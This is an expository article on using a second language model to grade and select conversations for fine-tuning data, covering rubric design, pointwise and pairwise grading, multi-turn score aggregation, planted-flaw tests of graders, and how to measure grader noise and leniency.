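# Using a second model to grade conversations for training data

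## How a grader model selects training conversations

Grader selection is a way of choosing the examples that a language model learns from. One model, the generator, writes the assistant's side of many conversations. A second model, the grader, scores each conversation. The developers keep the conversations that reach a cutoff score and train a third model, the student, on them. One model often fills two of these roles.

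A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of general text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations. The model reads both sides of each conversation, but developers usually compute the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, on the assistant's text alone. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, did this when they built LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models. A model trained this way learns to write what the assistant wrote, including any confident mistakes, because the loss does not measure whether a reply is sound.

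### Why developers discard part of the pool

There were usually too few training examples when people wrote them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the shift from human-written to model-written data, which turned the shortage into a surplus. *LASER* (2025), a paper on selection methods, notes that developers with so much data need some way to choose from it. *T-SHIRT* (2025) adds that synthetic datasets often contain redundancy and noise.

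Training on bad examples can make a model worse. In *ReSURE*, Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model that could already hold a conversation, separately on six public conversation sets. Before this training, the model scored 7.13 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, the set they had rated lowest for quality, lowered the score to 6.20, and ShareGPT, which they had rated as middling, lowered it to 6.08. The quality ratings matched the damage only loosely. UltraChat, in their top category, still lowered the score by 0.45 points, while WildChat, another middling set, did not lower it at all.

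In a conversation with several turns, an early mistake can also affect later turns. If the assistant misreads the request in its first reply, its later replies tend to build on the misreading, and the student trains on all of them. Du and colleagues argue that later turns are noisier anyway, since they depend on more context.

Instead of discarding conversations, Du and colleagues propose keeping them all and reducing the weight of those with an unusually high loss for their number of turns. This raised the score of the model trained on ShareGPT to 7.83. Filtering the data beforehand brought further gains, so the two methods can be combined. Discarding conversations also has a drawback, since a larger training set can make up for weaker data. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on growing portions of a graded pool. Performance rose on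 the best data, fell as weaker data was added, and recovered once the set was large. The case for discarding conversations is therefore strongest when the final training set will be small.

People selected training data themselves before they used models to do it. *LIMA* (2023) reported strong performance from a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 hand-picked examples, and contributors to the AlpacaDataCleaned project checked a popular public dataset by hand. Later in 2023, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues) used ChatGPT to do the checking, and scoring by model has since become routine.

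### From generator to student

Liu and colleagues document a full run of the process. They gathered prompts in English and Japanese from some twenty sources. For most of these, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote a reasoning passage and a final answer at each of three reasoning-length settings. For some sources, it also wrote a follow-up question as the user and answered it.

The team then applied three filters. A mechanical check removed responses that did not separate the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Next, gpt-oss-120b, now the grader, picked out questions about the model itself, which the team handled with separate data. Finally, it rated each remaining response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the team kept only responses that scored 5 on every criterion. They graded each turn separately, and if the second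 reply failed, they kept the conversation up to the end of the first reply.

Running the mechanical check first saves money because the grader has fewer samples to score. *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a family of legal models, used simple rules to remove truncated and duplicated samples before a grader scored the rest.

Requiring full marks on five scales still left most prompts with an answer in the training set. After all three filters, 95,585 of 105,120 prompts (91%) from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had an answer at the highest reasoning setting. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b gives high scores. *Bagpiper* (2026), which presents a model for audio tasks, ran two graders on the same pool with a cutoff at an average above 3 over five criteria. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large Chinese open-weight model, gave a median score of 3.19 and passed 75% of the pool, while gpt-oss-120b gave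 a median of 4.88 and passed every sample. The strictness of a cutoff is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the grader distributes its scores.

The students, one with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 32 billion, then trained for two passes over the selected data, with roughly 5.4 billion tokens per pass. Because gpt-oss-120b had both written and graded most of the answers, it may have given perfect scores to answers with the kinds of faults it makes itself.

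### Scoring one conversation or comparing two

The ratings in LLM-jp-4 are pointwise, meaning that the grader scores each conversation without comparing it to others. *RankJudge* (2026), a project for testing graders, includes instructions for scoring a conversation of several turns this way. The grader receives the whole conversation, reference material, and definitions of seven kinds of weakness. It writes an analysis naming the weakest round, if there is one, states whether the conversation contains a flawed reply, and gives an integer score from 1 to 10. The prompt includes a warning that the conversation may have no flaws.

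In pairwise grading, the grader picks the better of two candidates, sometimes with the option to call a tie. It doesn't have to apply a numerical scale consistently across thousands of separate gradings. Pairwise grading also suits training methods that use a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used such a method as a second stage after fine-tuning.

Comparisons are poorly suited to sorting a large pool. Scoring 10,000 conversations pointwise takes 10,000 gradings, while comparing every pair would take nearly 50 million. Developers can reduce that number by comparing only responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons also make the most sense, since it is hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. But the results then show only how a response ranks within its own group. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran small tournaments of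 this kind in *The Format is the Filter* and note that the winner of a weak group can score as high as the winner of a strong one.

The order of the two candidates matters too. In those tournaments, the response listed earlier always took the first position. On prompts with four candidates, one grader, a Nemotron model from Nvidia, chose the first-listed response as the winner 67.5% of the time, against an expected 25% if position had no effect. A DeepSeek model chose the last-listed response 44.6% of the time. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, but this doubles the number of comparisons. Most of the pipelines here use pointwise scores, which seems the right default for choosing what enters a training set.

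### Keeping conversations and choosing among responses

Selection can mean two different decisions. If a developer has one response per prompt, it means deciding which conversations to keep. When there are several responses per prompt, the developer can instead pick the best response to each.

Lambert compares two ways of selecting responses, using an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The first keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which gives five conversations, one per prompt. The second keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall, which may include two responses to the same prompt and none to another.

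Choosing per prompt preserves the mix of topics, but it keeps a response even when all four are bad. Filtering across prompts can reject all four, but this changes the mix of topics in the student's training data. In LLM-jp-4, at the lowest reasoning setting, 74% of the prompts in one general chat source survived the filters, compared with 54% in a mathematics source. Some of the rejected mathematics answers were presumably wrong, but the filters still left that source with a smaller share of the selected data than it had of the pool.

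Developers can combine the rules. Gondara and colleagues started with 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, kept the top-scored response to each prompt, and then kept the top 10, 25 or 50% of those across prompts. At 50%, student models trained on data selected by scores on a 1-to-5 scale did better than those trained on a random selection of the same size, according to all four models that compared their answers. So the scores were useful for choosing training data, but it is harder to tell how informative they are about any single conversation.

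### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a pool holds 10,000 candidate conversations, 6,000 good and 4,000 bad. The grader passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Bad conversations | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| All conversations | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

Precision and recall measure how well the filter worked. Precision is the share of kept conversations that are good, here 5,400 of 6,600, or 82%. Recall is the share of good conversations that the filter kept, here 5,400 of 6,000, or 90%. The student trains on more bad conversations when precision is low, and the developer loses more usable ones when recall is low. Raising the cutoff usually improves precision and lowers recall.

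Precision depends on the pool as much as on the grader. Suppose the generator had been worse, and only 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations were good. At the same pass rates, the grader would keep 1,800 good conversations and 2,400 bad ones. Recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall to 43%. A developer who looked only at the scores might not notice, since every conversation in the training set would have passed.

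With real data, nobody knows the true counts, and the only way to estimate them is to have people label a sample. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues did this in *DKL* (2026) for test questions about two technical manuals. Llama 3.1 70B had rated each question and its reference answer from 1 to 10, and the team dropped everything below 10. Experts examined 100 of the pairs from before filtering and judged 24 of them ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or unintelligible without their context. The filter had removed about 71% of those 24, so about seven had passed. The sample is small and contains test questions, not training conversations, but it shows that a pass rate near 30% for bad items is plausible.

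The filter cut the two sets by 26% and 32%. If the experts' sample is representative, only some of the removed pairs were ill-formed, and the filter also removed roughly 15% of the sound pairs.

Bhushan and colleagues also checked a related model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the different task of marking a model's answers right or wrong against a reference answer. The grader accepted 29 answers that came from the model's memory alone, and the experts agreed with 25 of those, a precision of 86%. It accepted 16 answers that the model gave with retrieved passages to work from, and the experts agreed with all of them. The answers from memory were longer and more rambling, and the human annotators disagreed more about them.

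In the invented pool, precision is 82% whatever kinds of errors the remaining 1,200 bad conversations contain. They could be a representative sample of the original 4,000, with varied faults such as clumsy replies and wrong dates. They could also be nearly all of one type that the grader misses, such as fluent explanations with a false step in the middle, and the student would then train on nearly 1,200 examples of the same kind of mistake. A developer therefore needs to know which bad conversations get through, and whether a second signal, such as agreement among several responses to the same prompt, would catch them.

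## Writing the rubric and scoring a whole conversation

Which bad conversations pass the filter depends partly on the rubric, the written criteria and scale that the developer gives the grader. A rubric for a single question and answer can be short, because the grader has only one reply to check. Conversations need more care, since some faults appear only when the grader compares one turn with another. (A turn here means a user message and the assistant's reply to it.)

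### Faults that a single turn does not show

In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) read customer-service conversations from a banking dataset and kept finding the same problems. Later turns drifted from the user's original request, and many conversations ended in long stretches of small talk. Some replies ignored the requested format, for example by offering general advice when the user wanted concrete steps. A reply that has drifted, or that repeats what the assistant said two turns earlier, may still be fluent and accurate, so a grader that sees it alone has little basis for marking it down.

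An early misreading is also hard to spot when grading a single later turn. The replies that build on it can be consistent with each other and still answer the wrong question. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, reviews evidence that models struggle to recover.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) give an example from their company's food-ordering agent. A user asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should confirm depends on what the cart contained a turn earlier. In their tests, the built-in grader did moderately well on faults visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did much worse on faults that involved the state of the cart or an earlier proposal.

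### Mean, minimum or one overall score

Suppose a grader scores the five turns of a conversation 9, 9, 8, 3 and 9 out of ten, and the developer keeps conversations that score at least 7.

| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the turn scores | 7.6 | Kept |
| Minimum of the turn scores | 3 | Discarded |
| One score for the whole conversation | Depends on the rubric and on whether the grader notices turn 4 | Uncertain |

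Under the mean, the bad fourth turn lowers the conversation's score by only 1.2 points compared with a 9 in its place. In a ten-turn conversation it would lower the score by 0.6, so a bad turn is easier to miss in a longer conversation. A plain conversation with 7 on every turn would rank lower, at 7.0, even though nothing in it is wrong. The student trains on every reply in the higher-ranked conversation, including the one that scored 3.

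The minimum catches that reply, but it also means a single grading error can discard a good conversation, and the risk grows with length. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 5% of good turns, independently of each other. The minimum rule would then discard 23% of flawless five-turn conversations and 40% of flawless ten-turn ones. This is a real problem because graders can give different scores to the same text on repeated runs.

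Switching rules also means the cutoff has to be reconsidered. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in conversation, takes the minimum across turns by default so that the score reflects failures. In its tests on Multi-IF, which measures whether models follow instructions over several turns, replacing means with minimums both within each turn and across turns lowered Qwen3-Max's score from 81.73% to 47.50% and GLM-5's from 52.63% to 7.13%. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, which is what matters for a leaderboard, but a cutoff that was sensible for means could discard most of a training pool scored by minimums.

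Keeping only the turns before the first failed reply, as the LLM-jp-4 team does, is a compromise. In the example, it would keep the first three turns and drop the last two, including a fifth reply that scored 9. That reply may not be worth much, though, if it builds on the mistake in the fourth turn.

These rules rely on turn scores, so they can only catch a contradiction between turns 2 and 5 if the grader's input includes turn 2 when it scores turn 5. Scoring the whole conversation avoids this problem, and it can work well. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared model graders with 12 human annotators on 37 conversations. GPT-5 reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97 on whether each conversation passed or failed, compared with 0.94 for the human baseline. However, the sample was small and came from a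 narrow domain. A single overall score also doesn't show which turn went wrong.

*CoReflect* (2026), a framework for evaluating conversations, combines the two approaches. The grader first writes short observations on every reply, then uses them to identify strengths and weaknesses across the conversation, and considers both when giving its ratings. This is probably the best option for selecting training data, since the grader sees the whole conversation and the developer still gets a record of where problems occurred. It requires more output per conversation.

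### What a usable rubric contains

*RankJudge*'s instructions for scoring one conversation are a good example to follow. They define seven flaws: contradicting an earlier turn, evading the question, burying the answer in a disorganised reply, inventing an answer, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask for clarification, and refusing needlessly. The definitions are specific. For example, a reply counts as forgetting an instruction if it looks competent but breaks a limit the user set early on, such as a request to skip one topic, so the grader has to check it against the earlier turns.

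A grader can detect a fault but file it under the wrong heading if the rubric has no category for it, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' study of an ordering agent. Their grader had three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring fault patterns, half of which fitted none of the three. Over 220 test conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes blocked a release, because the company's release check did not use the quality scores. This is one start-up's study of its own product, and it sorted the notes by keyword search, but the lesson also applies to training data, because a developer who keeps only the score loses the grader's notes.

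A rubric should also define the points on the scale. In the *RankJudge* instructions, a 10 means every turn is clean, and 7 to 9 means minor weaknesses of style. A conversation with one clear but moderate flaw gets 4 to 6, and one with a severe flaw or several bad turns gets 1 to 3. These anchors build something like the minimum rule into the overall score. If the fourth turn in the example has a clear flaw, the conversation can score 6 at most, however good the other four turns are. Li, Zhang and Ye evaluated their students with prompts that describe every second point from 0 to 10 and specify that a 10 should be rare, presumably to keep scores from clustering at the top.

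More detail may not always help. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared a simple scale with one that had detailed rules for each grade. It measured the grader's consistency across languages using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a question-answering set, with explanations requested, kappa was 0.32 for the simple scale and 0.22 for the detailed one. Consistency across languages is different from accuracy, so this result is little more than a reason to test a detailed rubric before relying on it.

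The range of the scale has some effect too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when the two match exactly. The correlation was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The type of task mattered far more. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, which are the closest to ordinary chat, the 0–10 scale did best but reached only 0.570. The layout of the scale can also shift scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends unconventional layouts, such as listing the grades in descending order or labelling them with letters. It also recommends including a full-mark reference answer where one exists.

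Graders tend to favour longer answers, so a rubric needs an explicit rule against rewarding length. Under the evaluation prompts from Li, Zhang and Ye, the grader must lower its scores for repetition, generic disclaimers and long preambles, and a short answer that fully covers the question should score higher than a much longer one that is equally correct. Without such a rule, a developer could end up selecting for padding and teaching it to the student.

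The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes from start to finish and a score that comes first cannot draw on an analysis that comes after it. *RankJudge* therefore has the grader write its analysis before the score. The evidence for this order is mixed. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* found better consistency when the grader also gave an explanation, but did not isolate the effect of putting it first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a grader agreed better with people when it gave the score first, which also cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10. That grader rated single passages from 0 to 2. Written reasons may help more with a whole conversation, where the grader has more to compare, but neither experiment tested this. Either way, the reasons help a developer see why good conversations are failing.

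When a rubric has several criteria, the grader can score them together or one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades each criterion separately in its main method because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, also grades each of its five criteria separately. It then combines the scores, with correctness counting for 30% of the total. This has the same problem as an average, since a conversation with zero for correctness and full marks on everything else would still get 0.70 out of 1. The LLM-jp-4 team avoided this by requiring full marks on every criterion.

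### How well graders find a planted flaw

A grader with a good rubric can still miss the flaws that the rubric names. To measure this, *RankJudge* uses pairs of conversations that GPT-5.5 wrote about the same reference document, with one flaw planted in a single turn of one of them. Both conversations put the assistant under the same kind of pressure, so that a grader can't identify the flawed one from the user's questions alone. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in each conversation asks about something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant in the unflawed conversation admits that the document doesn't cover it.

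GPT-5.5 then checked that the plan for each pair made sense, that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn, and that the document supported every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Disorganised replies were the hardest to produce: 130 of the 174 attempts failed the second check, mostly because the reply was still clear enough. The team also dropped pairs on which every grader gave the same result. People reviewed 120 pairs, and the team removed the 17 that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, along with the hardest 5% of pairs, where such problems were most common. This left 652 pairs.

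Each of 21 graders saw both conversations in a pair, along with the document, and had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A grader got credit only if all three answers were right. The team rated graders and pairs on one scale, similar to chess ratings. A grader has an even chance of getting credit on a pair with its own rating, and ten-to-one odds in its favor on a pair rated 400 points lower. The graders' ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

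The model that graded the LLM-jp-4 data, gpt-oss-120b, was second from the bottom, with a rating of 867. The median pair with a needless refusal or an invented answer was rated 849, so gpt-oss-120b would get about half of such pairs right. Pairs with a failure to ask for clarification were much harder, with a median rating of 1525. gpt-oss-120b would have about a 2% chance of getting that median pair right, compared with 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2% understates how well gpt-oss-120b notices flaws, because weak graders often found the right conversation and turn but labelled the flaw as evasion.

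One pair, about Monsanto's annual report, shows how an evasive answer can pass for a good one. The user asked how the risks to the company's two businesses were connected. The evasive reply mentioned competition, intellectual property and the share of foreign sales, but never explained how these would cause harm. Thirteen of the 21 graders got everything right, and four preferred the conversation with the evasive reply.

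In these tests the grader was told that one of the two conversations was worse. Pointwise scoring doesn't provide that information, so a smaller test on 100 pairs is more relevant to developers who use it. In that test, each grader scored every conversation alone, from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, enough for a cutoff to separate many of them. For the three weakest graders, the gap was under 1 point. Even this test was easier than grading most chat data, because the graders had the reference document.

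Better instructions may not make up for a weak grader. The team rewrote the prompt four times for Claude Opus 4.7, adding hints about easily confused flaws, decision rules and a step-by-step procedure. No version made it as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with the original prompt. This is only one case, but it suggests trying another grader before spending weeks on the wording.

### Replacing the overall score with narrow questions

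Li, Zhang and Ye propose a selection method, MDS (Multi-turn Dialogue Selection), in which a small model answers narrow questions about each turn instead of making an overall judgement. Formulas then turn the answers into scores.

The first stage selects for variety. It converts every user message into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averages the vectors for each conversation, and groups the conversations into 1,000 clusters. It then picks half the conversations in each cluster, one at a time, giving equal weight to how typical a conversation is of the cluster and how different it is from those already picked.

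In the second stage, Qwen3 8B lists the key entities, such as places or products, in each question and answer. For a given turn, let A be the set of entities in the assistant's answer, Q the entities in the user's messages so far, and P the entities in the assistant's previous answers. Then:

turn score = |A ∩ Q| / |A| + |A ∖ P| / |A|

The first fraction measures grounding, the share of the answer's entities that the user has mentioned. The second measures novelty, the share that the assistant has not mentioned before. If the answer has no entities, the turn scores 0. Suppose a user has asked about Lisbon and Porto, and the assistant has mentioned only Lisbon. An answer that names Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra gets 2/3 for grounding and 2/3 for novelty, for a total of 1.33 out of 2. The score does not depend on whether the answer's claims about those cities are true.

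Qwen3 8B also rates how well the form of each answer fits the request. A 2 means a clear match, a 1 means a partial match, such as a list with the wrong number of items, and a 0 means that the answer ignores the requested format or refuses. Its instructions are to disregard factual correctness. With T turns and ratings c₁ to c_T:

form score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

MDS discards conversations with a form score below 1 and ranks the rest by their mean turn score for entities. It then takes the highest-ranked conversations from each cluster, roughly in proportion to the cluster's original size, up to a budget of 10,000 conversations. Because both scores are means, a conversation with one bad turn can still pass. For example, form ratings of 2, 2, 2, 0 and 2 average 1.6, which is well above the cutoff.

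To test MDS, the team used it to select conversations from Baize, a general set of 54,456, and fine-tuned two student models on the selected conversations. They compared it with several alternatives, including a generic overall score from 1 to 10 given by Qwen3-32B. The table shows each method's average rank among ten methods over twelve measures, four on each of three test sets; a lower rank is better.

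| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rubric focused on consistency | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| Generic 1–10 score | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| Random choice | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| All conversations | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| No fine-tuning | 5.00 | 7.25 |

The generic score ranked about 0.9 places above random choice with both students, a modest gain for grading the whole pool. With Llama, it beat random choice on only three of the six measures scored by GPT-4o. Ranks also make small differences look large. On one of those measures, Llama got 8.16 out of 10 with MDS, 8.05 with the generic score and 8.00 with random choice. On TopDial, a test of task-oriented dialogue, Qwen did better on both GPT-4o scores before any fine-tuning than after training on the MDS selection.

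This evaluation also used a model grader, GPT-4o, which gave six of the twelve scores and extracted the entities for another three. Those three measure whether the student names the same entities as a reference answer, which is close to what MDS selects for. The last three scores compare the meaning of the student's answers with the reference answers and don't involve GPT-4o. MDS always came first or second on these, so its lead does not depend on GPT-4o alone. A second grader, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of comparisons between individual outputs, but the team reports no human ratings of the students.

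MDS also controls for variety, which the generic score does not, so variety could explain some of its advantage. To test this, the team ran MDS with Llama but without the first stage. On one of the GPT-4o scores, this version got 7.44 on MT-Eval and 6.46 on TopDial, compared with 7.21 and 6.29 for the generic score and 7.52 and 6.48 for full MDS. Most of the advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from the narrow questions.

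GPT-4o also labelled the faults in 1,000 conversations that only MDS had chosen and 1,000 that only the generic score had chosen. It found no fault in 87.0% of the MDS group and 79.5% of the generic group, and topic drift in 5.0% and 9.5% respectively. Contradictions were about equally common in both, at 4.5% and 5.0%. Li, Zhang and Ye suspect that this is because MDS keeps longer and richer conversations, which have more room for inconsistency. The formulas are another likely reason, since two replies can name the right entities in the right format and still contradict each other.

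## Measuring the grader's noise and severity

Suppose a grader scores one conversation five times with the same rubric and gives it 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7 out of ten, while careful human readers would give it 5. The variation between runs is noise. The average is also 2 points too high, which is a severity error, in this case towards leniency. Noise makes selection partly random for conversations near the cutoff. A severity error effectively moves the cutoff, so a developer who keeps everything this grader scores 7 or higher will keep conversations that people would rate 5. Researchers in educational testing have long measured both errors in human examiners, and their methods also apply to model graders.

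### Measuring both errors on one sample

A developer can measure both on the same sample of, say, 100 conversations from the pool. The grader scores each one several times with the settings planned for the full run, and people score them with the same rubric. The spread of the repeated scores around each conversation's own average gives the noise. For severity, the developer averages the grader's runs and compares the result with the human score. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, uses two measures for this:

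signed bias = mean of (grader's score − human score)

mean absolute error = mean of |grader's score − human score|

A positive signed bias means that the grader is lenient. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed bias, so a grader that is 2 points too high on half the conversations and 2 points too low on the other half has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 2. It helps to think of a score as having four parts:

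score = quality + severity + error on this conversation + noise

Quality here means the score human readers would give. Only the noise changes when the grader runs again with the same prompt. Averaging k independent runs divides the variance of the noise by k but doesn't change the grader's severity or its errors on particular conversations.

### Intraclass correlation

The usual summary of noise is the intraclass correlation, which also served earlier to compare human scores with model scores. Here the repeat runs of one grader take the place of the different raters. If B is the variance between conversations and N is the variance between repeat scores of the same conversation, then:

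reliability = B / (B + N)

A reliability of 1 means each conversation gets the same score on every run, and a reliability near 0 means the scores are almost all noise. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum. The formula doesn't involve human scores, so a difference between two conversations counts towards B if it appears consistently in the grader's scores, even if people would disagree with the grader.

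*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured grader noise in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model graded two responses to each of 29 tasks, from coding to role-play, and scored every response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

With the two graders pooled, 44.7% of the variance was noise. That is more than either grader's reliability implies (about 42% and 23%), presumably because pooling also counts some differences between the graders, or between a task's two responses, as noise. Repeat scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points. The average gap between a task's two responses was only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other. If two responses score 8 and 9 on single runs, the difference is therefore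 weak evidence that one is better.

Verdicts on whole conversations can be even less stable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models compare pairs of two-turn conversations from MT-Bench, three times each. The most consistent grader, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the pairs. The graders' scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, well below the usual target of 0.8. Pairwise verdicts flip easily when two conversations are about equally good, though, so these results don't show how noisy pointwise scores of the same conversations would be.

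### Averaging repeat runs

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps. If a single run has reliability R, the average of k runs has reliability:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

It follows from the definition above, with N replaced by N/k. For GPT-4o-mini, three runs give 3 × 0.575 / (1 + 2 × 0.575), or about 0.80.

| Runs averaged | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
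| 2 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The first few runs bring most of the gain in reliability. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. These figures match the formula but don't independently confirm it, because both come from the same variance estimates. The small sample also left the result uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.87 for the single-run figure.

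Suppose a conversation's scores average 7.3 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the cutoff is 7. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single run would reject the conversation about 31% of the time. The average of three runs would reject it 19% of the time, and the average of five 13%. A conversation that averages 9 would almost never fail, even on one run. It therefore makes sense to score the whole pool once and use any further runs on conversations within a point or so of the cutoff.

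Averaging scores from repeated runs can also make the grader's choices more accurate. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, where one of the four responses to each prompt is known to be the best. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and it got a prompt right if the best response had the highest score. Its accuracy was 71.7% with one run and 81.5% with the average of eight, and three runs were enough for most of the gain. Smaller models improved more, by 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano.

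Part of that gain came from breaking ties. A tie for first place counted as a mistake, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. A developer who only checks each conversation against a cutoff might gain less. Eight scores cost only about five times as much as one because the team requested them all in one call and paid for the input once. The extra cost should be smaller for long conversations with short gradings.

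Repeat runs matter most when the developer wants to pick the best of several similar responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a grader scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. It gave 68.6% of the versions the same score in all three runs, but the same version, or the same group of tied versions, scored highest in all three runs for only 41% of the tables.

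### Temperature zero and rewording

Developers can also reduce noise by setting the grader's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Yagubyan tested this on pairwise verdicts. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task. Temperature zero cut this to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

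Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's hardware and software, which can give slightly different results for identical requests. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, so position bias may explain some of the changes. Yagubyan's explanation is still plausible, because similar variation appeared in another study. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o mini as a grader at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and the grader's scores still varied.

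A stable score at temperature zero is not necessarily a better one. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three graders also judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Their accuracy, averaged over the consistent and inconsistent summaries, was:

| Grader | One run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
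| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off sampling by setting the temperature to zero was slightly worse than a single sampled run and 1.4 to 3 points worse than a majority vote of three. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts agreement with people. This is probably because temperature zero repeats the grader's most probable answer, which can differ from the average answer that averaging several sampled runs approaches. A developer who can run the grader only once per conversation loses little by using temperature zero, but three sampled runs should be better.

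Repeat runs with the same prompt can't reveal errors caused by the prompt's wording. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the comparison prompt and tried it on ten tasks with both graders. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Wording wasn't the only difference, because the second version also added step-by-step instructions. Some of the changes probably came from tasks where the verdict was already close. Even so, a developer who averages 50 runs under one prompt could get a very stable result that another reasonable prompt would reverse.

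Smaller edits to the grading prompt can also change the grades. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to grading prompts and estimated reliability across the variants. All seven graders fell between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a reply in a dialogue was understandable, but most were above 0.7 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. It is therefore worth checking reliability for each criterion in a rubric and running the sample with at least one reworded prompt.

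### When one or two runs are enough

A much larger study had more favourable results on noise. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also grade 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. Each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. On the Portuguese essays, nine of the 12 graders reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

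The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Reliability compares noise with the spread in quality, so it depends on the items being graded as well as on the grader. Yagubyan used pairs of good responses as a stress test, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, while Sunkavalli sampled essays from across the range of human scores.

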